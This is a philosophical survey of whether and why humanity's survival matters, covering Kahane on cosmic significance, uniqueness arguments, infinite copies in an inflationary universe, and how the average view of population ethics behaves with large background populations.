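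The change of mind seems right. He had complained that an extra value with this condition would hardly matter, since it would decide between survival and extinction only when total welfare was exactly zero. That is true only if preventing extinction requires no sacrifice. Suppose the future lives would have a total welfare of 10, and people now alive would have to give up 50 to prevent extinction. If only welfare counts, the sacrifice makes things worse by 40. If humanity's survival is worth an extra 100 as long as future lives are good on balance, the sacrifice makes things better by 60. So the extra value could make a large difference to how much we should do to prevent extinction, without ever requiring us to prolong a miserable future.

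Oddly, under the condition in the table, changing one life from 1 to −1 lowers total welfare by 2 but the value of the whole future by 102. A defender could avoid this sudden drop by letting humanity's extra value shrink gradually as people's lives get worse and reach zero when total welfare does. This is more plausible, but it makes humanity's value depend so closely on how people fare that it is harder to explain why that value isn't simply part of the value of their lives.

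A further difficulty is saying what the extra value is. One candidate is *rational activity*, the continued existence of beings who think and act for reasons. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025), argues that this view faces even stronger versions of the kind of objections raised against the utilitarian one. One objection, which echoes Narveson's remark about making happy people, is that we have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people. It is good to educate a child who exists, but her ability to reason doesn't seem to be a reason to have created her. Another is that a dystopia could contain plenty of rational activity, including the work of running its prisons.

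A conditional view, on which rational activity has value only when people's lives go well enough, could deal with the dystopia. It wouldn't answer the complaint about making rational people, which applies even when they flourish. Frick has a better answer to that complaint, because he doesn't have to say that we should create new examples of something valuable. Humanity already exists, and it continues through having children, much as a cathedral is preserved by replacing its worn stones. This answer works only if we value humanity as a particular thing. If we value it just for the reasoning that goes on in it, each new generation is another example of what we value, and Clifton's objection applies.

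## Whether other civilisations, or exact copies of ours, would make humanity matter less

People may value humanity for its reasoning, love or art, but these may also exist elsewhere. If they are common in the universe, humanity's extinction would remove only one example among many. Kahane thinks that we may be immensely significant if we are alone, but that our significance is "massively diluted" if there are many others.

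### Value and significance

People more often feel insignificant because the universe is so large. The observable universe contains around 300 sextillion (3 × 10<sup>23</sup>) stars. Kahane thinks this is irrelevant, because almost all of the universe is empty and nothing in the empty parts competes with us for attention. He quotes Russell's later remark that Isaac Newton was "very much smaller than a hippopotamus".

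Other valuable things can change something's significance (how much attention it deserves) without changing its intrinsic value. After a week with soldiers wounded in the American Civil War, Walt Whitman wrote to his mother that "nothing we call trouble seems worth talking about". Everyday troubles were as bad as ever, but they deserved much less attention than the soldiers' suffering.

In *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, Danaher (2013) defines the significance of an event as its value divided by the value of everything in the universe. Imagine a universe the size of a football field, containing only a child being tortured. The significance of the torture is 1. If ten thousand children are being tortured there, the significance of each child's torture is 1/10,000. Danaher considers dividing by the size of the universe instead, but then the torture would become more significant if the universe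 shrank to the size of a bedroom, which is absurd.

The formula can fail when a universe contains both good and bad. If our history has a value of 100 and another civilisation's has a value of −100, the total is zero, and we can't divide by it. We could instead ignore the minus sign when adding the values, so that each history would account for half of the total. Kahane's argument doesn't depend on these details.

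If nothing outside the Earth has value, then life on Earth has all the value there is, and Kahane concludes that only life on Earth has cosmic significance. Most of that significance would belong to humans if, as most people believe, our abilities make our lives more valuable than those of other animals. David Benatar objects that toads would then have impressive cosmic significance too. Kahane accepts this in his reply, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, but doesn't find it absurd, because a toad would be an astonishing thing if there were no life beyond the Earth.

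If the Grand Canyon is valuable even when nobody is looking at it, then so are the valleys of Mars and probably trillions of canyons on planets we will never see. Their combined value might far exceed humanity's. Kahane thinks it would be ridiculous to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all the canyons. He concludes that either landscapes are valuable only when someone contemplates them, or no amount of their value can match that of sentient and rational beings.

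God's existence would threaten humanity's importance more than other civilisations would. Craig thinks that humanity can have ultimate significance only if God exists, but Kahane thinks the opposite. In his view, we would be negligible beside a being of infinite value, so humanity could be the most important thing there is only if God doesn't exist.

Kahane thinks we lose most of this if there are many other civilisations, because our share of all value shrinks and we are no longer rare. He says it would then make "little difference" whether we continue to exist, and that our eventual extinction would matter less.

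### Whether cosmic significance makes sense

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, thinks that worries about cosmic significance are confused, because there is no measure of cosmic importance for us to fall short of. Renaissance humanists believed that human beings were very important in the scheme of things. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched, but also that their wretchedness was of the highest importance to God. Williams suspects that when Russell lamented how small and brief we are, he still assumed that we have a definite measure of cosmic importance and had merely decided that it was tiny. Williams thinks our activities can be significant or insignificant only from our own point of view, or perhaps from that of other creatures we might one day meet and respect.

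Kahane replies that Williams confuses how much we take into account with where value comes from. To adopt the cosmic standpoint is just to consider everything, and we can do that even if all value depends in the end on human attitudes. Someone who believes that value depends on human attitudes can still say it was bad when a prehistoric mammal died in agony, millions of years before anyone had an attitude to it. By the same reasoning, she can say similar things about a distant galaxy.

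Kahane seems right that thinking about the whole universe is no more confused than thinking about the whole Earth. But Williams's doubts apply to the Earth as well. He says we can't make sense of the idea that it is simply *better* for human beings to flourish than for insects to. We can only say that human beings are more important to us. If he is right, there is no impartial answer to whether the world would be better if humanity went on. This would be a problem for nearly everyone in the debate, including those who think extinction would be an improvement. But it wouldn't mean that other civilisations make us matter less. On Williams's view, human beings matter to us because they are human, which would still be true if the galaxy were full of other civilisations.

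Hughes traces our sense of insignificance to our lack of causal power, and objects that Kahane has misunderstood what troubles people. The famous laments about our insignificance describe how small and short-lived we are, and Hughes can't find one that mentions other civilisations. His own sense of insignificance, he says, gets worse, if anything, when he imagines that the rest of the universe is barren.

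Kahane tests whether people want causal power by imagining a device that lets us change the orbits of lifeless planets in faraway galaxies. Our causal reach would be enormous, but it wouldn't matter which way we moved the planets, and he doubts that anyone would queue up to use the device in the hope of becoming significant. Hughes may still be right about what *triggers* the feeling of insignificance, since people are not thinking about aliens when they look at the stars and feel small. But Hughes, too, values power only as a means, so the feeling is little evidence of how important our survival is.

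### Our share of value and the difference we make

On the total view, a finite background population adds the same value whether humanity survives or goes extinct, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Distant civilisations therefore reduce our share of all value but not the difference our survival makes. Kahane's claim that our survival would make "little difference" is true only in proportion to everything else.

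Kahane's later paper makes the role of proportion explicit. He defines a thing's importance as how much difference it makes to the intrinsic value of some domain, such as a family, a country or the universe, compared with other things in that domain. He says we can measure that difference by how much value the thing brings about, or by how much there would have been without it. Either way, its importance depends on what else is in the domain, just as whether an object is small for a room depends on what else is in the room. He adds that in a densely populated universe our importance would be very small but not zero.

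That is a reasonable account of what "important" means, but importance in this sense isn't a good guide to action. Someone who could free only one of the ten thousand tortured children in Danaher's example couldn't excuse walking away by pointing out how many others there were.

Comparisons with other things matter when those things compete for our help. A doctor in Whitman's hospital should ignore a blister while a man in the next bed is bleeding to death, because treating the blister would take time that the man needs. But distant civilisations don't compete with us in this way, because nobody can send them the money that people now spend on preventing pandemics. Other good causes on Earth do compete with work on humanity's survival, but they are the same whether or not there is life in the Andromeda galaxy. A being who could help any civilisation in the universe might reasonably spend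 very little time on ours, but we can't help the others.

Kahane concludes that if we are alone, our survival has a "cosmic urgency" on top of our ordinary reasons for wanting to stay around. If our reasons depend only on the difference we make, being alone doesn't create this urgency by itself. It could if it meant that nobody would ever take our place, or if rarity made us more valuable. Kahane also points out that if we are alone and fail miserably, we will have made the value of the entire universe negative. But this makes avoiding failure more important only if, as Parfit seems to have thought, it matters especially whether the total is above zero.

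### Whether being rare makes humanity more valuable

Kahane thinks that the emptier the universe is, the more special we are, and that this adds to our value. Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, doubts that being unique makes anything better. A toothbrush accidentally made in the shape of a corkscrew is unique, but nobody would value it for its own sake. Defenders of rarity can reply that rarity increases the value only of things that are already valuable.

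Bradford's main objection starts from the premise that if something makes the world better, we have at least some reason to bring it about. If uniqueness adds value, then we have some reason to destroy all but one of the about 650 remaining Stradivarius violins, because that would make the survivor unique, even if the loss of the others is a much stronger reason not to. Similarly, if we found life on another planet, we would have some reason to destroy it to keep the Earth unique. Bradford thinks we have no reason at all to do either.

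Someone could answer that the reason exists but is too weak to notice. Bradford replies that uniqueness would then add very little value, too little to explain why we would go to such lengths to protect the last Stradivarius. By contrast, musicians take the Stradivariuses we have now on aeroplanes and in taxis. She says she would take a bullet for the last one, but isn't so sure she would for one of several.

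Bradford explains the difference by *irreplaceable value*. Something has this value if some of the properties that make it good could never belong to anything new. For example, nobody can make another piano that belonged to the late Glenn Gould. If the Sistine Chapel burned down, artists might create new works of equal or greater value, but they couldn't restore the value that was lost. A thing can be irreplaceable in this sense without being the only one of its kind, as each of the 650 violins is. Human history presumably has irreplaceable value too, which is consistent with valuing humanity as a particular thing. But Bradford denies that the world becomes better just because more of what it contains is irreplaceable. If she is right, humanity gets no extra value from being alone that it would lose if other civilisations exist.

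However, another explanation of our concern for the last violin is more helpful to Kahane. Perhaps it is very good that there are *some* Stradivarius violins, while each additional one improves things by less. The same could be true of civilisations. The table compares this idea with simple addition, using made-up figures.

| Number of civilisations | Total value if each adds 100 | Total value if each adds half as much as the one before |
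|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 175 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 199.8 |

In both columns of values, more civilisations are always better, so we never have a reason to destroy another one. But if there are ten civilisations and one dies out, the loss is 100 in the middle column and only about 0.2 in the right-hand one. If value levels off as it does in the right-hand column, other civilisations would make our survival matter less in absolute terms, not just relative to everything else.

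Whether the value of additional civilisations levels off depends on what we are counting. It may be wonderful that someone understands the laws of nature, and only slightly better that a tenth civilisation understands them too. But pain keeps adding up, because the ten-thousandth tortured child suffers as much as the first, and it is hard to see why happiness should be different. So someone who values humanity as an example of intelligent life could accept Kahane's claim, but someone who values it for the individual lives it contains has no reason to.

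### The evidence on whether we are alone

Lo Sapio (2024), in *The Ethics of Astrobiology and the Cosmic Bet Argument*, argues that science increasingly suggests we are alone. He appeals to the Fermi paradox. If civilisations were common, we might expect to have noticed one by now, and we haven't. He also appeals to the Rare Earth hypothesis, the idea that complex life needs an unusual combination of conditions, including a suitable star, liquid surface water and neighbouring planets of the right size.

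Neither point is strong evidence. As Lo Sapio allows, other civilisations may be too far away for us ever to detect. The list of conditions comes from the only inhabited planet we know of, so it is difficult to tell which conditions life needs and which just happen to be true of the Earth.

Scientists also disagree about how often intelligence evolves once life has begun. Humans appeared fairly late in the period during which the Earth can support complex life. In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued from the timing of this and earlier transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, that some of these steps would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On that view, life stays simple on nearly all the planets where it begins. Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged this "hard steps" model in *Science Advances* in 2025. They suggested that the steps may have happened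 late because the environment had to change first, for example by oxygen building up in the air, and that they may not have been so improbable once it had. The newer, longer estimates of how long plants will survive also weaken the argument from timing a little, since they imply that humans didn't appear quite so late.

Lo Sapio thinks this uncertainty is a reason to bet on our significance and delay extinction as long as we can. If we are alone, our extinction might be a disaster for the whole cosmos, and if we aren't, it would still be bad for us. But this argument assumes that our future would be good. If we are alone, we are the only beings who can fill the universe with happiness or misery, and being unsure whether we are alone doesn't help us predict which we will do.

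Intelligent life could also be extremely rare without our being alone. If only one star in 10<sup>30</sup> ever had a civilisation, ours would almost certainly be the only one in the observable universe. But space may go on far beyond what we can observe, and if it is infinite, even this rate would give infinitely many civilisations.

### Infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that some of these civilisations would be exact copies of ours. Their argument combines quantum mechanics with the theory of inflation, which says that the early universe went through a period of extremely rapid expansion:

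1. In practically all versions of the theory, inflation has stopped in our region but will never stop everywhere. The theory also implies that regions like ours are infinitely large.
2. We can therefore divide space into infinitely many parts of any given size, each of which develops independently.
3. According to quantum mechanics, only a finite number of different histories can take place in a finite part of space over a finite time. If two histories are too similar, they don't count as separate possibilities.
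4. So, with probability 1, every history that has any chance of happening takes place infinitely many times.

It is a little like shuffling a pack of cards. The cards can be in only so many orders, so anyone who shuffled them for ever would get every order again and again.

If the argument is right, there are infinitely many planets exactly like the Earth, with exactly the same people on them. Infinitely many others were exactly like it until today but will develop differently from now on. Humanity dies out within a century on some of these and lasts for millions of years on others. Knobe and colleagues call the regions containing these planets "unquestionably real", which is surely too confident, since we can't observe them and don't know whether space is infinite. But the possibility is a good test of whether non-uniqueness matters, because it is hard to imagine humanity being less unique.

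Their example is a novelist deciding whether to work on his book or watch a sitcom. Friedrich Nietzsche imagined that everything we do will recur infinitely many times, which would make the novelist's choice seem very important. In an infinite universe, his choice may instead seem not to matter, because whatever he does, infinitely many people exactly like him will work and infinitely many will watch television. Similarly, whatever we do about nuclear weapons, infinitely many civilisations like ours will survive and infinitely many won't.

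Knobe and colleagues reply that the answer depends on why we cared, and they consider four kinds of concern, one of which is concern for oneself. A woman who wants to go jogging wants to do it *herself*, so it doesn't help her that infinitely many women just like her are already out running. If Scheffler is right that people's own projects need a human future, the copies don't meet that need either. If there are no future people here, a medical researcher will have no patients to cure, even if her exact double has plenty.

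Exact copies wouldn't affect concern for particular people either. A father who sees his daughter crying runs to comfort her. Learning that infinitely many identical girls are crying for the same reason wouldn't discourage him, because he cares about *her*. The same goes for people who want humanity to survive because they are attached to particular people or institutions on this planet.

Concern for uniqueness is much more vulnerable to the existence of duplicates. If the universe contains infinitely many exact copies of a painting, a collector who prizes it because nothing else is like it is mistaken. If it also contains copies of humanity, we would be mistaken to fear extinction on the grounds that nothing even remotely like the human race would remain. Knobe and colleagues ask whether the collector needs the painting to be unique in the whole universe, or only within 10<sup>100</sup>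 parsecs (a parsec is about three light years). Humanity would still be rare in this second sense, because anyone looking for another like it would have to travel unimaginably far. Someone who values rarity therefore has to decide whether it depends on how many examples there are or on how far apart they are.

The remaining kind of concern is for totals, and here the copies cause a problem that ordinary neighbours don't.

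### Why we can't add to an infinite total

Knobe and colleagues give the example of someone who donates to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity, to increase the number of goldfinches in the world. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, the donation can't increase the number. Likewise, if there is already an infinite amount of happiness, nothing we do can increase the total, which is a problem for the total view.

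Suppose there are infinitely many civilisations, each with a value of 1. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + … if ours survives and 0 + 1 + 1 + … if it dies out. Both sums are infinite, and the second is no smaller. If infinitely many civilisations have a value of 1 and infinitely many have a value of −1, there is no fact about what the total is, because it depends on the order in which we add them. If we alternate good and bad ones, the running total never gets further than 1 from zero. If we take two good ones for every bad one, it grows without limit, though we still reach every civilisation eventually.

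If the total value in the universe is infinite and humanity's survival can't change it, then neither can curing a disease or starting a war. That is so hard to believe that it seems more reasonable to revise the total view than to conclude that nothing we do matters. Measuring our share of all value instead doesn't help, because a finite amount is a zero share of an infinite one, so every war in history would have no significance by Danaher's formula.

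Knobe and colleagues think we can keep the spirit of utilitarianism with some technical changes, and they cite proposals by philosophers including Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. They don't go into the details, but they say one important implication is that someone who increases the total happiness of a finite group of people, and affects no one else, is doing the right thing. We look only at where the outcomes differ, rather than comparing two infinite totals. In the example where our civilisation either survives or dies out, the differences are (1 − 0) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, which adds up to 1, so survival is better by exactly as much as it would be if we were alone.

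Humanity's impermanence helps us compare its survival with its extinction now. Since humanity will end one day, and can reach only a limited part of space before it does, only finitely many people's lives depend on whether it survives now. If it could last for ever, that number might be infinite, and the comparison could become impossible again.

We need two further assumptions to apply the repair to extinction. One is that a person who never exists counts as a zero. We need this because extinction determines who will exist, as well as making people less happy. Defenders of the total view will readily accept this assumption, but defenders of the asymmetry won't.

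We also have to assume that our choices don't affect the copies. Knobe and colleagues assume that people should consider only what their actions *cause*, and the novelist can't causally affect his copies. But if he decides to work, he has good evidence that most of them are working too, because they are so much like him. Some philosophers think we should take such evidence into account. If they are right, his decision bears on infinitely many people, and the rule for finite groups doesn't cover it. That would hardly make his choice less important, though, since he would in a sense be deciding for all the others too.

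### Whether a copy's experiences count separately

So far it has seemed obvious that when someone on Earth and her exact copy are both happy, there are two experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers whether there might be only one. He calls the view that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences *Duplication*, and the view that they have only one *Unification*.

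Copies might make us matter least if Unification is true and every possible human brain state exists somewhere. Humanity's extinction would then remove no experiences from the universe. Comparing the outcomes place by place wouldn't reveal a loss, because the same experiences would exist either way.

Bostrom rejects Unification because it implies that nobody can cause pain in an infinite universe, where every possible pain already exists. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because a brain in exactly the same state exists somewhere else. Unification also makes a person's consciousness depend on events in other galaxies. Your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain was ever in, and stop at 10:34.

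The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends something like the opposite view in *One Self* (1990). He imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that a single person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that, whatever this implies about *persons*, there are two brains throughout, and each can have its own experience.

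The argument about torture may not persuade someone who thinks that the number of experiences is a fact, since facts can have unwelcome implications. Bostrom replies that the question of how many experiences there are gets part of its meaning from what it implies for ethics and for evidence. His point about evidence is harder to resist. Scientists have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 because of a fault. We can trust our reading because accurate ones are much more common than faulty ones. But if identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, each possible experience of a reading occurs once, and accurate ones are no more common than the rest. Anyone who accepted Unification would therefore lose much of her reason to trust astronomy,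 including the observations that led her to believe in the copies.

Even if a copy's experiences are separate from ours, they might add less value. McGinn suggests in *The Value of a Life* that we usually value a life on the assumption that the person has no duplicate. Wei Dai supports the idea with a thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. Suppose we all live in a computer simulation, there are 100 identical copies of it, and the organisation running them is almost out of money. It can either keep one copy running for certain and shut down the rest, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way, so a utilitarian who counts every copy fully should be indifferent. Dai prefers the certain option and guesses that most people would too, because extra identical copies don't seem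 to add much.

Most people would probably agree, but perhaps only because they want to make sure that *someone* survives. One of Dai's readers suggests imagining that another organisation is certain to keep 50 more copies running. The gamble then looks much less reckless. If there are infinitely many copies of us, we are always in this situation, so we can learn little about how much our own civilisation adds from a preference for playing safe with the last copy.

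The simulated lives could also be ones of constant agony instead of ordinary ones. If extra copies add very little, then switching off 99 of the 100 would do very little good, even though each copy contains billions of people who feel their own pain. That seems clearly wrong. Someone could say that copies of happy lives add little while copies of miserable ones count in full, but this further asymmetry between happiness and misery would need its own defence.

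## How averaging makes humanity's value depend on everyone else

If extra copies of us add less and less value, the value of our survival depends on who else exists. On the average view, a world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so the value of our survival depends on all other beings, not only on copies of us. The existence of a flourishing civilisation in another galaxy could then determine whether it is good for humanity to survive.

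The average view makes humanity's value depend on everyone else because, unlike the total view, it isn't separable. Adding the same background population to two outcomes can change which of them is better on the average view.

Suppose *n* people have lifetime welfare *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …, *w*<sub>n</sub>. Three views give the value of their world as follows:

| View | Value of the world | When an extra life makes it better |
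|---|---|---|
| Total | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub> | Its welfare is above zero |
| Critical-level | (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *c*) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − *c*) + … + (*w*<sub>n</sub> − *c*) | Its welfare is above the fixed level *c* |
| Average | (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>) / *n* | Its welfare is above everyone else's average |

Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a number that rises with the size of the population but eventually levels off. An extra good life can therefore count for almost as much as on the total view when there are few people, but it matters almost only through its effect on the average when there are very many.

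Critical-level views are separable too, because each life adds a fixed amount whoever else exists, but variable-value views are not.

Few philosophers accept the average view, but one attraction is that a high average means people are generally flourishing. Grill (2023) points out in *The Sum of Averages* that an enormous total welfare could instead come from a great many people with lives barely worth living. The average view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since a huge population of such people has a very low average.

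### When survival would lower the average

If *n* beings have an average welfare of *a*, and we add *m* people with an average of *f*, the overall average changes by *m*(*f* − *a*)/(*n* + *m*). This is positive only if *f* is greater than *a*. So on the average view, humanity's continued existence is good only if future people will have a higher average welfare than everyone else, including past people, animals and any aliens.

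Suppose there have been 100 people with a welfare of 5, and there will be another 100 with a welfare of 8 if humanity survives.

| Who else exists | Average if humanity ends | Average if humanity survives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| 1,000 aliens at 10 | 9.55 | 9.42 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 aliens at −10 | −8.64 | −7.25 | +1.39 |

The future people have the same good lives in each row, but their existence makes things worse when there are flourishing aliens. Kahane claimed that other civilisations would dilute our importance. On the average view, they can even make our extinction an improvement.

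If the aliens are miserable, the average view implies, even more strangely, that humanity should continue even if all its future lives would be miserable too. Suppose those lives were all at −5, so that everyone living them would have been better off never existing. The average in the last row would still rise from −8.64 to −8.33, because the humans would be less miserable than the aliens.

The problem arises even without aliens. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives the example of ten people, each with a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. The average view therefore implies that it is better to create the one person whose life is worse than nothing than the two whose lives are better than nothing. Parfit gives a similar example with two hells. In the first, ten people are in agony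 for fifty years. In the second, ten million people suffer equally intense agony for fifty years minus a day. The average view ranks the first as worse because each person there suffers for one day longer.

### Why ancient lives become relevant

Killing people with below-average lives would raise the average if we counted only people now alive, as a defender of averaging might do to try to avoid some of these problems. McMahan reports that Parfit's answer was to include everyone who ever lives. Killing someone whose life is going well then lowers the average, because the victim still counts and has a worse life than they would have had.

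This leads to an objection that McMahan raised in 1981. If the average includes everyone who ever lives, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Those facts seem irrelevant. Parfit later made the same point about the ancient Egyptians. Philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection, because a discovery about ancient Egypt could show that a child we thought had made the world better had made it worse.

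McMahan also shows that, if we judge by average welfare, past people can affect which of two groups we should create, even when both groups would raise the average. Suppose there are 10,000 people with a welfare of 1, and we can add either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. Adding the larger group brings the average to 4.64, and adding the smaller one brings it to 5.45, so the smaller group is better. Suppose we then discover that a million people lived in the recent past, also with a welfare of 1. The averages become 1.36 with the larger group and 1.05 with the smaller one, so the larger group is better, even though nothing has changed for anyone in either group.

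Grill tries to keep the appeal of averaging without making ancient lives relevant. He proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year, and adding up the averages. The welfare of someone born today is then averaged only with that of her contemporaries. The view also gives us a reason to want humanity to last, because each further period of good lives adds to the sum, while a period in which nobody is born adds nothing.

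But whether other people were born in the same year seems no more relevant than whether they were born in ancient Egypt. Tarsney and colleagues imagine an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child. An ocean she can't cross separates her from the Egyptians of her time, yet on Grill's view their prosperity could make it bad for her to have a child with a good life. If animals count, parents might do better to avoid conceiving in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch. Flourishing aliens would also still be a problem if they lived at the same time as us.

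Grill's view can even rank one outcome above another in which the same people exist and everyone is better off. Suppose two people born in the first period have welfare of 21 and 31, and one born in the second has 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. Now suppose the person with 21 is born in the second period instead, and everyone loses 1. The first period has one person at 30, and the second has two people at 20 and 10, with an average of 15. The sum rises to 45, although everyone is worse off. The ordinary average view at least doesn't have this implication.

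Some theories that violate separability are less implausible. Tarsney and colleagues consider a view that objects to inequality only between people who have some significant relationship, such as belonging to the same political community. On this view, the fact that a child would be much worse off than her neighbours can be a reason not to create her. That may be wrong, but her neighbours could at least be relevant to the decision in a way that the ancient Egyptians could not. Distant civilisations are like the Egyptians in this respect, so someone could care about equality on Earth without thinking that the value of our survival depends on whether those civilisations exist.

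### What happens when the background is very large

Tarsney and Thomas show that it is only partly right to expect the average view to make extinction a minor matter in a crowded universe because one species can hardly affect the average.

Suppose 100 beings already exist, each with a welfare of 5. We can either add 100 people at 8 or give 10 of the existing beings 2 more each. We can compare this with the same choice when 10,000 beings already exist at 5.

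| | Adding 100 people at 8 | Giving 10 beings 2 more each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the average with 100 beings | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Rise in the average with 10,000 beings | about 0.030 | 0.002 | about 15 |
| Gain on a critical-level view with *c* = 5 | 300 | 20 | 15 |

With *n* existing beings, the first option raises the average by 300/(*n* + 100) and the second raises it by 20/*n*. The numerators, 300 and 20, equal the gains on a critical-level view whose critical level is the existing average of 5. The denominators differ only because the first option adds 100 people, and this difference matters less as *n* grows. As a result, the average view's comparison of the two options approaches that of the critical-level view.

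Tarsney and Thomas prove that this holds in general. For any two options, if the background population is large enough and has an average welfare of *c*, the average view agrees with the critical-level view whose critical level is *c* about which option is better. As the background population grows, the average view also comes arbitrarily close to agreeing about *how much* better that option is, relative to other differences in value.

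This explains McMahan's example. With a critical level of 1, the group of 100,000 people at welfare level 5 is worth 400,000 and the group of 1,000 at level 50 is worth 49,000. The average view ranks the smaller group higher when there are 10,000 other people, but a formula from Tarsney and Thomas implies that it ranks the larger group higher once there are more than about 12,800. The million past people we discovered in the example far exceed that number.

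In a crowded universe, then, our survival has a smaller absolute effect on the average but may have a higher priority. In the table, adding 100 people makes about a fiftieth of the difference it made before, yet it has gone from 7.5 times as important as helping existing people to nearly 15 times. This is because the presence of others reduces the effect of helping existing people even more than it reduces the effect of our survival. Kahane's remark that our survival would make "little difference" if others exist is true of the absolute effect, but someone deciding what to do has to compare the available options.

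On the average view, the existence of many other beings would also make a late end to humanity more valuable relative to an early one. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far with a welfare of 1, nobody else exists, and 10 billion people will live in each future century with a welfare of 2. If humanity lasts another 100,000 years, the average rises by 0.99. If it lasts another billion years, the average rises by almost exactly 1, so the additional 999.9 million years add hardly any value. But if there are also 10<sup>20</sup> other beings with a welfare of 1, the longer future raises the average about 10,000 times as much as the shorter one, because the increase is almost proportional to the number of future people.

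When the background population is large enough, variable-value views give the same results as the average view, and several egalitarian views come to resemble additive views that give more weight to the welfare of people who are badly off. One egalitarian view is an exception. It multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks towards zero from the worst-off person to the best-off. If enough beings elsewhere have a welfare of 100, this view implies that adding someone at 99.9 makes the world worse, sometimes so much worse that no number of extra lives above 100 could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas write that this "seems crazy to us."

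### How many others there are

The mathematical result matters in practice only if the background is large. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, roughly ten times as many as are alive now. But if animals have welfare, they count too, and far more of them have lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals, and a similar calculation gives at least 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates over the last 500 million years.

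For comparison, if 10 billion people live in each century for another billion years, there will be 10<sup>17</sup> future people. If our descendants settled other star systems in the numbers Bostrom thinks possible, humanity's future would be much larger than the background. But the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach. If such civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence and belong to the background. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident of this than of their figures for animals.

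To see what such numbers imply, they imagine 10 billion people now alive with a welfare of 1, and 10<sup>17</sup> future people with a welfare of 2 who will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, and the background has an average welfare of zero. They then calculate how much present welfare it would be worth giving up to make the catastrophe slightly less likely. For a reduction of one in a billion, their results come to the following:

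| View and background | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| Average view, no background | 0.0000002% |
| Average view, 10<sup>13</sup> beings | 0.0004% |
| Average view, 10<sup>20</sup> beings | 2% |
| Critical-level view with *c* = 0, any background | 2% |

Without background beings, the average view gives survival no special priority, and no priority at all if future people would be only as well off as people are today. With 10<sup>20</sup> background beings, it is as demanding as the critical-level view. The number of future people may therefore settle the matter even for those who adopt the average view to prevent that.

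Whether the average view favours humanity's survival depends on the average welfare of the background population, which nobody knows. If most background beings are small animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero and may well be slightly negative. The average view would then closely resemble the total view, except that it might count adding some lives slightly worse than nothing as an improvement. It would also lose much of its advantage over the total view, because it too would rank adding enough people with lives barely worth living above adding a smaller number with wonderful lives.

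If most background beings belong to advanced civilisations, their average welfare could be very high or very low. Suppose it is 10, and there are vastly more than 10<sup>17</sup> of these beings. The same calculation then implies that people now alive should give up 8% of their welfare to make humanity's extinction one in a billion *more* likely. On the average view, a large background makes it matter a great deal whether we survive, but doesn't guarantee that our survival would be better than our extinction.

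### Leaving some of the others out

One could resist these results by counting a mouse for less than a person in the average. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this seems to conflict with the ideal of giving everyone's interests equal consideration, and that it wouldn't help much anyway. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested that a mouse might count for a fiftieth as much as a person. If all the mammals in their estimate counted like mice, they would still be equivalent to about 10<sup>16</sup> people. Weighting animals by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex would leave about 10<sup>13</sup>, a thousand times the present human population. But the table shows that the difference between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> matters when humanity's whole future is at stake. At 10<sup>13</sup>, the average view still gives survival a high priority, but only a five-thousandth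 of the priority that the critical-level view gives it.

A different response is to average only over beings whom our choices could affect, which excludes ancient Egyptians and unreachable aliens. But it is odd to prefer an act because it improves the part of the universe in our future when it makes the universe as a whole worse. Tarsney and Thomas also show that the restriction can put people with the same values in conflict.

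In their example, an earlier agent must create either one person at welfare level 0, who will die before a later agent chooses, or one person at −1, who will still be alive then. The later agent must create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

- If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later agent ignores that person, who is now in the past, and creates one person at 6. From the earlier agent's standpoint, the average is 3.
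- If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later agent has to include that person. Creating three people at 5 gives an average of 3.5, and creating one at 6 gives only 2.5, so the later agent creates three. The average is 3.5 from both standpoints.

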